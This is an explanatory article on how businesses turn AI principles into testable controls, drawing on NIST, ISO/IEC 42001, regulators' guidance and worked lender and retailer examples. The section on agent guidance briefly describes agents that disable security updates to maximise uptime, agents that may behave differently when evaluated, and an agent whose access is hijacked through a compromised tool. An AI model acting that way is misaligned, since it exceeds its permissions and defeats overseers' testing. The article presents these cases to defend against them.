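# AI safety and ethics best practices for businesses, and the gap between published principles and working controls

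## What are AI principles, policies, controls and assurance?

Business practice in AI safety and ethics consists of the rules, measures and checks that a company uses to stop its AI from harming customers, staff or the public. It applies to ordinary firms, such as a bank that scores loan applications with a supplier's software, and to the companies that train the models underneath such software. Many firms publish statements of the values they intend to follow, and governments, standards bodies and consultancies publish guidance on how to follow them. Changing how staff build, buy or use a system takes much more work than writing a statement, so a company can easily publish one without making the changes.

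An AI principle is a published statement of a value that a company says its AI will respect, such as fairness or human oversight. An AI policy is an internal rule about what staff must or must not do with AI. A control is a specific measure, with an owner, that prevents, detects or corrects a specific failure. Assurance is the use of evidence and review to give someone justified confidence that a claim about a system is true. Everyday usage is looser, and a web page titled "our AI policy" often contains only principles.

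### From a principle to a proof

If a lender's website promises that a human oversees important decisions, that promise is a principle. It leaves open which decisions are important, who the human is and what overseeing involves, so the lender could claim to honour it by having a manager glance at a chart once a month.

A policy closes some of those gaps. Suppose that under the lender's handbook, staff may not refuse a loan on the model's score alone, and a trained credit officer must review every refusal before it is sent. Unlike the principle, this rule is specific enough that staff can clearly break it. But the handbook does not prevent a busy employee from sending a refusal letter without the review.

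The lender needs a control for that. Its software could hold each refusal letter until a credit officer has opened the applicant's file, recorded a decision and given a reason, with the head of lending answerable for the arrangement. This control prevents failures, while a weekly report that flags officers who always agree with the model, or who clear files in a few seconds, would detect them.

Assurance is evidence that the arrangement works. Someone outside the lending team tries to send a refusal letter without a review. They also repeat the reviews for a sample of refusals from the whole year to see whether the officers caught the model's mistakes. They then report the results to those who rely on them, perhaps the board or a regulator.

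The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word "assurance" to accountancy and divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the results against benchmarks, and communicating them. It also calls principles the "what" of AI governance and assurance techniques and standards the "how". This distinction is useful, but it leaves out the step of correcting the problems that assurance finds. For example, the lender can learn from a bias audit that its model treats two groups differently, but it still needs some other measure to correct that.

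Accountants also supply the most useful test of whether a control works. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of US listed companies. Its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, separates design effectiveness from operating effectiveness. A control's design is effective if the control would do its job when run as prescribed by people with the necessary authority and competence. Its operation is effective if it does run as designed and the person running it has that authority and competence. The lender's review step could pass on design and fail in operation if the officers are too junior to overrule the model.

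The PCAOB also ranks the kinds of evidence an auditor can gather. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to show that a control is effective. Tests over a longer period provide more evidence than tests over a shorter one. A control can deviate now and then and still be effective. An auditor needs more evidence to conclude that a control works than that it doesn't.

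Some of this applies less neatly to AI. An auditor can usually tell whether an invoice matches an order by repeating the check. Deciding whether a credit officer gave a loan file real thought takes judgement, even with a complete log of the officer's clicks.

### Developers and deployers

The lender in this example probably did not build its model. A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses it in its own business. European Union law calls the developer a "provider", according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company can be both, for example if it builds a hiring tool and uses it to hire. Most organisations are only deployers. The British trade association techUK says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that most buy AI rather than build it, which makes purchasing one of the points where they have most control.

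By the time a deployer signs a contract, the developer has already chosen the training data, trained the model, and decided which tests to run and how much to disclose. The developer may also change the model later. The deployer can still choose the task, restrict who uses the tool and with what data, hold outputs for review, write conditions into the contract and switch the system off. A deployer that promises "fair AI" is therefore making a promise that depends partly on the developer's decisions.

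The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that, according to outside assurance firms, lack of access to information about AI systems hinders their work. This information can include training data and the models themselves. The firms under review may withhold it to protect commercial secrets, because they are in a hurry to deliver, or because they don't know what risks their systems pose. A customer with a standard supply contract is unlikely to get more access.

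Lawmakers have begun to write this division into law. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, due to take effect in January 2027, limits a developer's liability to the uses it intended, marketed or contracted for, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Deployers carry the duties to individuals. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, they must tell consumers before using such a system in a consequential decision, send a further notice within 30 days if the system materially influenced an adverse decision, and offer meaningful human review on request, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender that refused credit using a model sold for marketing would presumably struggle to shift the blame to the seller.

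### Where corporate AI principles came from

Companies began publishing AI principles in large numbers after 2016. In the standard survey, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 of them, including Google and SAP, which published theirs in 2018, and Microsoft, IBM, Intel, Sony, Deutsche Telekom and OpenAI. Government agencies issued 18, and most of the rest came from universities, international bodies, charities and professional associations. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34 documents. No African or South American country had one of its own.

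Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents under eleven values, of which five appeared in more than half of the documents:

| Value | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, accessibility, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution |
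| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

No value appeared in all 84 documents. The least common, solidarity, appeared in six. Human oversight, which the lender promised, is not one of the eleven headings.

The counts overstate the agreement, partly because the categories are so wide. A company that promised accessible products and a regulator that wanted a right of appeal would both count towards justice and fairness. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents disagreed about what the values meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. On transparency, some documents proposed that developers disclose source code, and others that they disclose a system's limitations. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical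 solutions. Few documents defined responsibility, and they differed on whether it lay with developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry". Some proposals also conflict, such as collecting larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias and giving people more control over their own data.

Critics suspected from the start that companies were publishing principles to head off regulation, which later writers called ethics washing. At least one prominent developer has since changed its vocabulary. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025 and found the word "ethics" or a variant of it in only 16. The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief and was quoting his previous job title. In 2024 alone, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times. Word counts can't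 show whether conduct got better or worse, and safety claims may well be easier to check than ethics claims.

Companies still publish AI principles, but some of the new ones describe how a model should behave, while those of 2018 mostly described how a company meant to behave. In September 2026, for example, Microsoft sought comments on a code that would ban its models from certain actions (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

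### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

The best-known argument that principles do little by themselves is Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Several reviewers had noted that the new AI principles resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. This lent them credibility, because medicine has used its principles for decades with some success. Mittelstadt replied that the principles work in medicine because of supporting conditions, four of which AI development lacked: common aims, professional norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and enforceable accountability.

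Mittelstadt argues that medicine has common aims because a doctor's first duty is to the patient, and law and professional codes enforce that duty. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and their employers owe their main duties to shareholders. The interests of developers, customers and affected people can conflict, so applying a principle becomes a contest between them. One objection is that medicine has commercial pressures too, since hospitals have budgets and drug companies seek profits. Mittelstadt answers that strict regulation keeps those pressures from overriding the patient's interests. This is a fair answer, but it makes common aims depend heavily on accountability, so the four conditions are less separate than they appear in the list.

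Little has changed here since 2019. The closest thing to a new duty was in Colorado's original AI Act of 2024, which would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, a much weaker duty than a doctor's duty of loyalty. The state replaced the act before it took effect and dropped the duty of care, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

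Medicine's norms grew out of its failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses. Each time, the profession ended up with more specific duties. Software engineering has codes from its two large associations, the ACM and the IEEE, but Mittelstadt finds them short and theoretical, and in most countries engineers need no licence, so they cannot lose one for misconduct. He also doubts that better norms would come easily, because developers may never see the people their systems hurt and a large team can rarely trace a fault to one member or decision.

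Work on this has begun, though more for the people who check AI than for those who build it. In June 2026 the British government set up a consortium to develop a profession of AI assurance, led by BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's first tasks, which include writing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. O'Sullivan (2026), *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reports a speech in which BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, compared the need to the qualifications and oversight of doctors and lawyers, and conceded that the field was still emerging. In a YouGov survey of over 2,000 British adults, summarised in Engineering Council's *Industry news*, 85% agreed that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to join a register and follow an independent code. BCS also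 recommends compulsory registration, but its support is weaker evidence than the survey because it is a candidate to uphold the standards.

On methods, Mittelstadt argues that nobody can deduce a working rule from a principle. Each step from principle to norm to technical requirement involves a new choice between values, and agreeing on the principle does not justify those later choices. In the lender's case, everyone might agree that humans should oversee important decisions and still disagree about whether reviewing only refusals is fair to applicants who get a loan at a very high interest rate. Hospitals settle such questions through ethics committees, accreditation and accumulated precedent, and clinicians seldom appeal to the high-level principles directly. When he wrote, the equivalent methods in AI, such as involving affected people in design, had mostly stayed in universities, and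 it was hard to show how far a finished product reflected the values used to design it.

Many AI assurance methods now exist, but it is less clear how well they work. The UK government's 2024 guidance lists bias audits, impact assessments (written analyses, made before deployment, of whom a system could harm and how) and technical standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation runs its processes. The US standards agency NIST also has a risk framework. The UK government's 2025 roadmap says that standards for AI are still developing and that the quality of assurance services is unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The roadmap postpones certifying assurance processes, partly because a certificate might suggest a consensus that does not exist.

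Accountability has changed most, at least in law. In 2019 a patient could sue a negligent doctor and a medical board could end the doctor's career, but AI had little comparable accountability outside areas such as data protection. The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors (the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). Legislators have postponed its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those inside other products (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). Colorado's replacement law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can pursue them, and a court challenge by x.AI could delay enforcement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*,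 2026). These penalties fall on companies, and engineers do not risk losing the right to practise. Mittelstadt wanted attention to move from individual professionals to the businesses that employ them, so he would welcome part of this, but he also proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

How much the remaining gaps matter depends on whether medicine is the right comparison. Mittelstadt shows that principles are not enough, and admits that they have not fully succeeded even in medicine, but he does not show that a field needs all four supports. Financial reporting looks like a counterexample. A company's bookkeepers work for the company and swear no oath to the investing public, so investors depend on legal duties, tested controls and an independent auditor. If AI is more like accounting than medicine, its lack of proven methods is a bigger problem than its lack of a Hippocratic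 tradition.

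## What does best-practice guidance tell a business to do?

A company that wants working methods as well as values will usually look to guidance. Standards bodies, regulators and security agencies have published a great deal of it and largely agree on what a business should do, but they offer much less help in deciding how much a business needs to do.

### Twelve common recommendations

Twelve recommendations recur across the guidance.

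| Recommendation | What the company does | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists every AI system in use, with its purpose and owner | Nobody in charge of risk knows that a system exists |
| Risk tiers | Sorts uses by how much harm they could do | A loan model gets no more scrutiny than a spelling tool |
| Impact assessment | Works out, before deployment, whom the system could harm and how | The project team overlooks people outside the project |
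| Data rules | Sets standards for the source, quality and use of data | Personal data leaks, or a model learns from bad records |
| Testing before release | Measures accuracy, bias and security against set targets | Customers are the first to find the faults |
| Human oversight | Gives someone the power to review, change or stop what the system does | A model's mistake takes effect before anyone sees it |
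| Supplier checks | Examines a vendor's evidence and writes duties into the contract | The company inherits flaws in a product it can't inspect |
| Monitoring | Tracks the system's performance after release | Performance declines as customers or the model change |
| Incident response | Plans who will contain a failure, repair it and tell those affected | Harm continues while staff work out who should act |
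| Training | Teaches staff the system's limits and their own duties | Staff misuse the system or trust it too much |
| Documentation | Keeps records of designs, tests and decisions | Nobody can explain a decision or trace its cause |
| Accountable person or committee | Gives a named person or group authority over the system | Each team assumes that another is handling the problem |

The inventory comes first because a company can't assess a system it doesn't know it has. AI often arrives without anyone deciding to buy it, for example when a supplier adds a feature in a software update or an employee opens a free chatbot account.

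Some of the other items catch different problems, even though they look redundant. An impact assessment might reveal that the lender's model harms applicants who can't obtain the documents it relies on, even if the model passes every accuracy test. Tests before release use past data, so the lender needs monitoring to see how the model performs after a recession changes who applies for loans.

Risk tiers matter most after the inventory, since they determine how much of everything else a system gets. It is tempting to put the most advanced technology in the top tier. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, advises its examiners differently in a framework issued with the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff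 with internal drafts. (The title is less dramatic than it sounds. As Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains, a White House order of September 2026 told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and left legal definitions alone for now.)

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released version 1.0 of its voluntary framework in January 2023. That version is still current, although NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says a revision is under way. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). Those deletions alone would not change the framework's basic structure.

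NIST's AI Risk Management Framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. As *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) summarises them, a system should work reliably for its purpose, be safe, withstand attacks and faults, protect privacy and treat people fairly. People should be able to understand its outputs, and the organisations behind it should be open about it and answer for its results. To achieve this, a company carries out four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. According to an unofficial summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, these functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

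**Govern** covers the whole organisation. The company sets its policies and risk tolerance, assigns roles, trains staff, keeps the inventory and decides how to deal with suppliers. At the lender, the board would decide who is responsible for credit models and what happens when a model exceeds the agreed error rate.

**Map** concerns one system. The company records the system's purpose, its users, the setting, the outside components it depends on and the people it could affect. The lender would write down what the score is for, what data it uses and what happens to applicants after a refusal. The company should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead.

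In **Measure**, the company chooses metrics, tests the system against the seven characteristics, and notes the risks it can't measure. The lender might compare error rates between groups of applicants and check whether credit officers understand what a score means.

Under **Manage**, the company uses the results to rank the risks and decide whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also plans how to monitor the system, respond to incidents and switch the system off.

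Govern applies at every stage, while the other three functions can apply to specific systems at specific stages. Most companies would start with Map once the basics of Govern are in place, then repeat the cycle as the system changes. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says its actions are not a checklist and not necessarily a sequence. Companies may also choose the categories that suit them. "We follow the NIST framework" is therefore a weak claim, because a company could say it after adopting only a handful of the subcategories.

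The subcategories are short. Under the one on human oversight, for example, a company should define, assess and document its oversight processes in line with its own policies. A separate playbook, also voluntary, lists suggested actions for each subcategory.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. It covers twelve risks that such systems create or make worse, and Dhiman counts more than two hundred suggested actions. The risks include "confabulation", NIST's word for confident false statements, and "human-AI configuration", which includes relying on a system too heavily. Others include data privacy, information security, harmful bias, intellectual property, environmental impacts, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Weapons information is mainly a problem for the model's developer. A lender with a customer-service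 chatbot would probably spend most of its time on false statements, privacy, security and the supply chain.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. Accredited bodies can certify a company against it, which they cannot do with the NIST framework. ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure with ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its existing management system to cover AI.

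The requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10, which follow a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. Under Clause 4, the company identifies its role, such as AI provider or customer, and decides which parts of the business the management system covers. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning authority. Clause 6 covers planning, including risk assessments and, according to Dhiman, impact assessments for systems with high potential impact on individuals, groups or society. Clause 7 covers resources, competence and documents. The company carries out its plans under Clause 8, checks them through monitoring, internal audit and management review under Clause 9, and corrects what went wrong under Clause 10.

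Annex A then lists 38 controls in nine groups:

| Group | Controls | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Writing an AI policy, aligning it with other policies, reviewing it |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, and a way for staff to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computing power and skills a system needs |
| Impact assessment | 4 | A process for assessing effects on individuals, groups and society |
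| System life cycle | 9 | Requirements, design, testing, deployment, monitoring, logs |
| Data | 5 | Acquisition, quality, preparation and origin of data |
| Information for others | 4 | User documentation, outside reports of harm, notice of incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Responsible use, and keeping to the intended purpose |
| Third parties | 3 | Dividing duties with suppliers, partners and customers |

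Three more annexes give guidance on putting the controls in place, list risk sources such as model drift (a model performing worse as conditions change), and give advice on using the standard in different sectors.

The word "control" is misleading in Annex A, because most of the entries are less specific than the lender's control, the software that holds back each refusal letter. Under the testing control, for example, a company defines and documents how it will verify a system and when it will use those methods, but it chooses the tests and the pass mark. It can also leave out an Annex A control if it justifies the omission in a statement of applicability.

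The standard is stricter than NIST's framework in one respect, because a company that claims to conform must meet all of Clauses 4 to 10 and justify its choices about the annex. But those requirements govern the organisation's processes. As Dhiman points out, the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law.

### Guidance for AI agents

Both frameworks predate the widespread use of AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. An agent that misreads an instruction may delete a file or pay the wrong supplier before anyone notices. Most official guidance on agents came out in 2026.

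The most cautious advice comes from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including ASD's ACSC. Their *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since dropping the process may be safer.

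The guidance sorts the risks of AI agents into five kinds. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs. Design and configuration risks include checking permissions only once, when the system starts. Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways, such as disabling security updates when told to maximise uptime. Structural risks arise when an error spreads between connected agents and tools. Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct which component caused an outcome.

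One of their scenarios shows how these combine. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it wide access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's powers, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action, so people reviewing them would probably miss the attack for some time. Giving the agent less access would have limited the damage even if nobody had spotted the attack.

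Most of the agencies' remedies follow from that. Each agent should have its own identity and only the access its task requires, with temporary credentials for sensitive actions. The system should check permission for each request. Agents should be unable to alter their own logs, and should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Companies should start with narrow tasks and give an agent more freedom in stages, reducing it after failures.

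The agencies are less confident about testing. They warn that agents may behave differently when under evaluation, and that gaps in current methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably. If they are right, a company should rely more on restricting what an agent can do than on its test results.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) takes a similar view on engineering in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. The framework has four parts: limiting risks in advance, making humans accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers fixed technical limits to written instructions. If an agent should never use a tool, the company should block it rather than just tell the agent to avoid it. Buyers should look for logs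 of an agent's actions and a separate identity for each agent. If the supplier can't provide these, the buyer should narrow the task or find another product.

In April 2026, three federal regulators issued revised guidance on model risk for US banks that explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI, as Sullivan & Cromwell noted. The OCC's November framework covers both. Its sixteen components are grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The assurance group concerns evidence that controls keep operating effectively.

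The documents differ on how much a business should let agents do. The OCC includes credit decisions and payments among the uses its examiners may see, and IMDA would allow high-stakes actions with human approval. Under the cyber agencies' advice, the lender could have an agent collect documents but shouldn't let one handle refusals at all. The cyber agencies still write at length about approving high-impact actions, presumably because they expect many organisations to go further than they recommend. Their caution seems the better starting point for a company that can't yet test its agents well, though the company will give up some useful automation.

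### How three documents word human oversight

Human oversight appears in all three documents. To apply any of them, the lender would have to decide which actions need approval, how many approvals to check afterwards, and who can stop a launch.

ASD's ACSC and its partners call for a human approval checkpoint where "the cost of error is high", giving system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples. They say the system's designers or operators must decide where the checkpoints go, never the agent. IMDA's triggers for approval include high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set for themselves. The OCC states its overarching principle more vaguely, writing that the intensity of a bank's controls "could increase" with the possible consequences and that riskier uses "may warrant" more direct oversight.

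None of this settles whether refusing a £2,000 loan is high-stakes. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications, so a refusal letter would need approval. Taken literally, the example would also cover every routine reminder, and IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of everything is impractical at scale. The lender has to decide which cases need approval, and including fewer of them costs less.

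The advice on checking human reviewers is better, but it gives no thresholds or sample sizes. IMDA recommends regularly auditing human oversight and tracking two indicators: the share of an agent's actions that people reject or change (the override rate) and the time they take to respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything without thought, or that the system is usually right. IMDA doesn't say how low is too low. The cyber agencies recommend combining human review with automated log analysis, but they don't say how many cases a human should read.

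Sample size makes a large difference. Suppose that 2% of the lender's proposed refusals are wrong, and an auditor reviews a random sample of them again. The chance that the sample contains no wrong refusals is about 36% with 50 files (0.98 to the power of 50) and about 2% with 200. If it contains none, a careful officer and one who approves everything would look the same. A lender that checked 50 files a year and one that checked 200 could both say that they regularly audit human oversight.

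Authority to stop a launch gets the least attention. In IMDA's illustrative division of duties, leaders define permitted uses, product teams build and test, security teams set minimum protections and look for weaknesses, and users report problems. No one is explicitly responsible for refusing a release. The cyber agencies want companies to assign responsibility for errors, and the OCC's oversight pillar covers who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use. A head of lending could hold all of those responsibilities and still lack the power to delay a product that the chief executive wants to launch this quarter.

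Banks can't treat the OCC's framework as a rulebook on such points either. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

### The case for and against general guidance

Leaving out the numbers is reasonable. NIST intends its framework for organisations of every size and sector, whatever they use AI for. A rule that a person must approve every decision might suit a hospital system that can cancel surgeries, but it would be impractical for a spam filter. Fixed figures also go out of date quickly, and the OCC expects to revise its framework as the technology changes.

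General guidance also gives people a common vocabulary. A lender can ask a software vendor for an impact assessment, and both will know roughly what that involves. Lawmakers can refer to the same guidance. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI Act would have let companies rely on the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as part of a legal defence. The state has since replaced that Act.

Some companies do fill in the details. In a case study published by IMDA, the Chinese technology company Tencent describes its coding agent's default settings. The agent can read files without asking, but it needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. It also needs approval to run system commands or fetch material from the network, and a suspicious command triggers a new request even if the user has approved similar ones before. This is Tencent's own account of its product, so it isn't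 evidence that the settings work. But it shows that engineers can turn general advice about "significant checkpoints" into specific controls that auditors can test.

However, these documents have less in common than their shared vocabulary suggests. Consultancies and others publish tables that match each ISO clause to a NIST function and an article of the EU's AI Act. Dhiman argues that these tables hide differences in legal force, in what each document governs and in what it means by risk. For example, EU law classes credit scoring as high-risk largely because it appears on a list. Under NIST's framework, the lender assesses the risk in context, and under ISO/IEC 42001 it examines whether its own processes deal with that risk. A lender could complete every row of such a table and still not comply with the Act.

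The OCC wrote for a single industry that it already supervises closely, and its main principle still relies on "could" and "may", so the need to serve many sectors doesn't fully explain the vagueness either. Regulators may reasonably be wary of setting numbers before they have evidence for them. That leaves the company to choose the threshold, the sample and the person with the power to say no, and it also pays for any delay they cause. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues, 2025) describes a "huge gap" between guidelines and implementation, and choices like these can contribute to it.

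Guidance could narrow that gap without imposing the same figures on everyone, by recommending that each company write down its own threshold, its sample size and the name of the person who can stop a launch, with reasons. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires written reasons for omitted controls. The lender might still choose badly, but an outsider could see its choices and check whether it followed them.

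## How is a principle turned into a control that works?

General guidance omits thresholds, sample sizes and names. A company can fill these in by starting from what could go wrong and working towards something it can test. For example, an invented online retailer has an AI assistant that answers customers and can issue refunds. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that real products like this are on sale. The assistant handles 50,000 conversations a month, and the retailer's website promises that its AI treats every customer fairly.

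### From a promise to a number

Nobody can test fairness in general, so the retailer starts with hazards, the specific ways the assistant could treat someone unfairly. It might refuse a refund the customer is owed, or describe a refund policy that doesn't exist. It might refund a customer who argues but refuse a polite one with the same claim. It might also leave someone with an unusual problem no way to reach a person.

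A Canadian tribunal has already held an airline liable for a mistake of this kind. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, recounts how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a discounted bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight. The article argues that customers have little reason to fact-check a chatbot that carries the company's brand and does the job of its service staff.

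The retailer then writes a measurable requirement. In any month, no more than 1% of conversations may contain a refund decision or statement that contradicts the published policy and that staff have not corrected by the end of the next working day. Two people who read the same transcript should usually agree on whether it counts as an error, though they might disagree on whether it was "fair".

This requirement captures only part of the principle, because a harsh refund policy, applied consistently, would fully meet it. The retailer therefore also needs to measure whether similar customers get similar results, and someone has to ask whether the policy itself is fair. The 1% threshold is also a choice, and it allows 500 uncorrected errors a month. The retailer could sensibly start from the error rate of its human staff, though many companies have probably never measured theirs.

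Legislatures sometimes set the numerical threshold for a control. From January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers who are stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A company can then use timestamps to check whether it is keeping a promise of access to a human, although quickly connecting a customer to an unhelpful person would presumably satisfy the rule.

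### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

The retailer needs controls of all three types, and could start with these:

| Control | Type | What it does | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rules | Preventive | A separate program checks the order, date and amount before any money moves | Request refunds that break each rule |
| Spending limits | Preventive | The assistant can refund up to £100 per order and £5,000 a day in total; staff handle the rest | Request £101, then many small refunds on one order |
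| Transcript review | Detective | Staff compare conversations with the refund policy | Plant transcripts with known errors and count how many staff catch |
| Alarm | Detective | The owner gets an alert if refunds or refusals reach twice their usual rate | Replay the records of a bad day |
| Repair | Corrective | Staff contact affected customers, pay what they are owed and fix the cause | Trace past errors from discovery to payment |
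| Off switch | Corrective | All conversations go to staff | Use it at a quiet hour and time how long it takes |

IMDA advises preferring fixed limits to written instructions, so the retailer puts the refund rules in a simple program that rejects every refund requested after 30 days. But no such program can determine whether a jacket arrived torn or the customer tore it. Errors of judgement will get past the preventive controls, so the retailer also needs people to look for them.

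### How many errors get past the reviewers?

Suppose a trial shows that the assistant makes an error in 2% of conversations, which is 1,000 errors a month. If reviewers read every transcript by the next working day and catch 70% of the errors, they correct 700 and miss 300. The rate of uncorrected errors is then 0.6%, which meets the requirement but still leaves 3,600 wrong answers or decisions a year.

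Reading all 50,000 transcripts at two minutes each would also take almost 1,700 hours a month, the work of more than ten full-time employees. If the reviewers read a random tenth instead, they would see about 100 of the errors and catch 70, leaving 930 uncorrected, a rate of almost 1.9%. The retailer can use a sample to estimate how often the assistant goes wrong, but this doesn't help customers whose conversations nobody read.

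Whether it's worth checking everything depends on the consequences of an error. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who wants to minimise the total time spent on checking, repairs and the consequences of missed errors. In this model, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is higher than κ / (c − R), where κ is the average time needed to find an error, c is the time lost if it is missed and R is the time needed to repair it, all in minutes.

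Suppose the retailer's reviewers need two minutes to find an error and five to repair it. If a missed error takes an hour of staff time to fix later, the threshold is 2 / (60 − 5), or 3.6%. The assistant's error rate is only 2%, so checking every conversation would waste time. If a missed error takes ten hours to fix, the threshold falls to about 0.3%, well below the assistant's rate, and checking every conversation would save time. This is a good argument for reading every conversation about an expensive order and only a sample of the rest.

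The retailer has to include customers' losses in c, though. A customer who is wrongly denied a £40 refund and gives up uses no staff time and saves the retailer £40. If c leaves out customers' losses, the retailer will follow the formula and ignore exactly the errors that the principle was about.

### Evidence on human review

The 70% is still an assumption. The retailer needs its reviewers to catch at least half of the 1,000 errors to stay within the 1% limit, and research on people who check automated work suggests they may not catch even that many.

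The main worry is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Psychologists distinguish between following wrong advice and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). A reviewer could make either mistake here, by agreeing with a wrongful refusal or by overlooking an invented policy.

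Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted errors in the figures. Participants corrected 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table. They corrected only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for which figures counted, even though the rules were on the screen.

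This matters for the retailer because many of its errors will involve rules. If half of the 1,000 errors were wrong numbers and half were misapplied rules, reviewers with the same catch rates would find 565 and miss 435. If all were misapplied rules, reviewers would miss 690 and the retailer would fall short of its target. Trained staff who know the refund policy should do better than online workers did on a short, unfamiliar task, but the retailer would need to measure how much better.

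Beck and colleagues also made half of the participants enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those participants accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. The retailer can at least avoid making disagreement harder than agreement. If reviewers have to write a reason for overturning a decision, they should have to write one for upholding it too.

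The rarity of errors is another problem. More than half of the figures that Beck and colleagues scored people on were wrong, but only one in 50 of the retailer's conversations contains an error. People who search images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% just because targets became rarer. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was cut from 50% to 1%. This effect also occurs among trained radiologists and airport security officers.

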